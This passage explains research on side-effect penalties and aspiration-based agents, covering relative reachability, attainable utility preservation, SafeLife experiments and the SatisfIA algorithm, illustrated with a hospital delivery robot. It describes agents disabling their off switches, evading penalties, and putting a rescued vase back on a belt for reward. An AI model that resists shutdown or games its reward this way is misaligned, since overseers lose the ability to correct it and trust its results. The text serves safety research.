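In one small grid world, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A simpler penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could restore the baseline, was at its maximum whichever way the box moved, so the agent took the shortest path. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that made more states unreachable, so the agent pushed the box aside instead.

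The baseline matters as much. When it was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When it was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step avoided both problems. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

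Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, the penalty that Armstrong's helper robots evade. It replaces states with a set of other goals. If Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i after an action, then

> penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

They divide this by the agent's total ability to achieve the goals, multiply the result by a weight, and subtract the product from the reward. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down would gain much more ability by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that.

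The table shows which versions behaved as intended in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

| Penalty | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
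| Attainable utility, compared with the start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As few as five random goals were enough, which suggests that an action that spoils one goal often spoils many others, including ones the designer forgot. The penalty's weight still had to be chosen carefully, because reaching the target ended the attempt and removed all the agent's abilities. With any weight above 1, the penalty outweighed the reward and the agent never finished.

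*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. In one task, a penalty based on a single auxiliary goal, derived from random exploration, cut disturbance to 39% of the unpenalized agent's level and raised reward by 11%. In another task, disturbance fell by only a quarter. In a third, both disturbance and reward fell. A heavy enough penalty again made the agent stop moving.

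These penalties would do little to protect the porter's time, though they are better suited to preventing broken equipment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that they protect the agent's own options. Taking 8 minutes of the porter's time barely changes what the robot can do next, so it would incur almost no penalty unless one of the auxiliary goals depended on the porter being free.

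They may also suit costs that an agent leaves for later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, without giving it a reason to interfere with other people, though its method for larger environments was not yet reliable. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current plan. In one example, a robot had to move a block to make room for another. At a small extra cost, the planner moved the first block somewhere harmless rather than onto a blue area needed for a later task. The method requires a good estimate of which tasks will follow.

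In a more recent method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several smaller models score how far each action departs from a cautious alternative. The penalty weight on their scores rises after a harmful action and falls slowly otherwise. In a text-based adventure game, with a target of 15%, avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. The method requires someone to observe each harm, and controlling the long-run rate offers little protection against a rare disaster.

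### Aiming for a range instead of a minimum

Under all these remedies, the agent still searches for the lowest cost, and so for anything the designer left out of that cost. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, removes that search. Its agents try to keep certain quantities within target ranges, called aspirations. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering economic output. Any policy that does this is acceptable, so the agent can choose among such policies based on safety.

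Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm. With a single quantity, such as delivery time, it works as follows:

1. For every state and action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve.
2. It picks a candidate action using safety criteria and gives that action a target as close to the current range as the action allows.
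3. If that target lies outside the range, it picks a second action on the other side and chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into range.
4. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target for the rest of the task and repeats the process.

Suppose the hospital robot must average exactly 10 minutes per delivery, and the back route, which takes 12, ranks best on its safety criteria. If it offsets the back route with the 4-minute dash, it has to dash on a quarter of deliveries. If the average can instead be anywhere from 9 to 12 minutes, the robot can take the back route every time. A wider range therefore gives the safety criteria more influence over the choice of route.

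The method also handles several quantities at once, including probabilities. A success floor and a set of caps can be combined into one target region, such as a success probability of at least 0.95 and staff time of at most 2 minutes. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall inside the region if some policy can put them there and the agent's model of the world is correct. The amount of computation at each step grows only in proportion to the number of available actions.

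However, the guarantee covers only averages, so the robot could still give the porter an 8-minute job on a quarter of deliveries. The proof also assumes that the world is finite, that no state recurs, and that the agent knows the world's probabilities. A real hospital meets none of these conditions exactly.

For choosing among acceptable actions, Dima and colleagues propose several criteria:

- **Disordering potential:** the agent avoids situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to.
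- **Departure from a default:** it prefers actions that a trusted policy would probably take.
- **Variance:** it prefers plans whose results stay close to the average.
- **Randomness:** it chooses partly by chance, since a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The paper advises against minimizing any of these criteria, because an agent that did so could exploit their flaws. Instead, the agent combines the criteria into a score and is more likely to choose actions with better scores. The paper doesn't test whether this reduces harm. In 2024, SatisfIA described its work as exploratory, without clear conclusions. It also acknowledged that an agent might get others to do the maximizing, a problem it left for later.

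An agent that gives up minimization is no longer pushed toward the plan with the largest hidden cost, although it still doesn't take that cost into account. If the hospital robot chose at random among its five plans, it would use an average of 4 minutes of staff time per delivery, half as much as when it minimized energy. If it chose at random between the two plans that meet all four caps, the average would be 1 minute.
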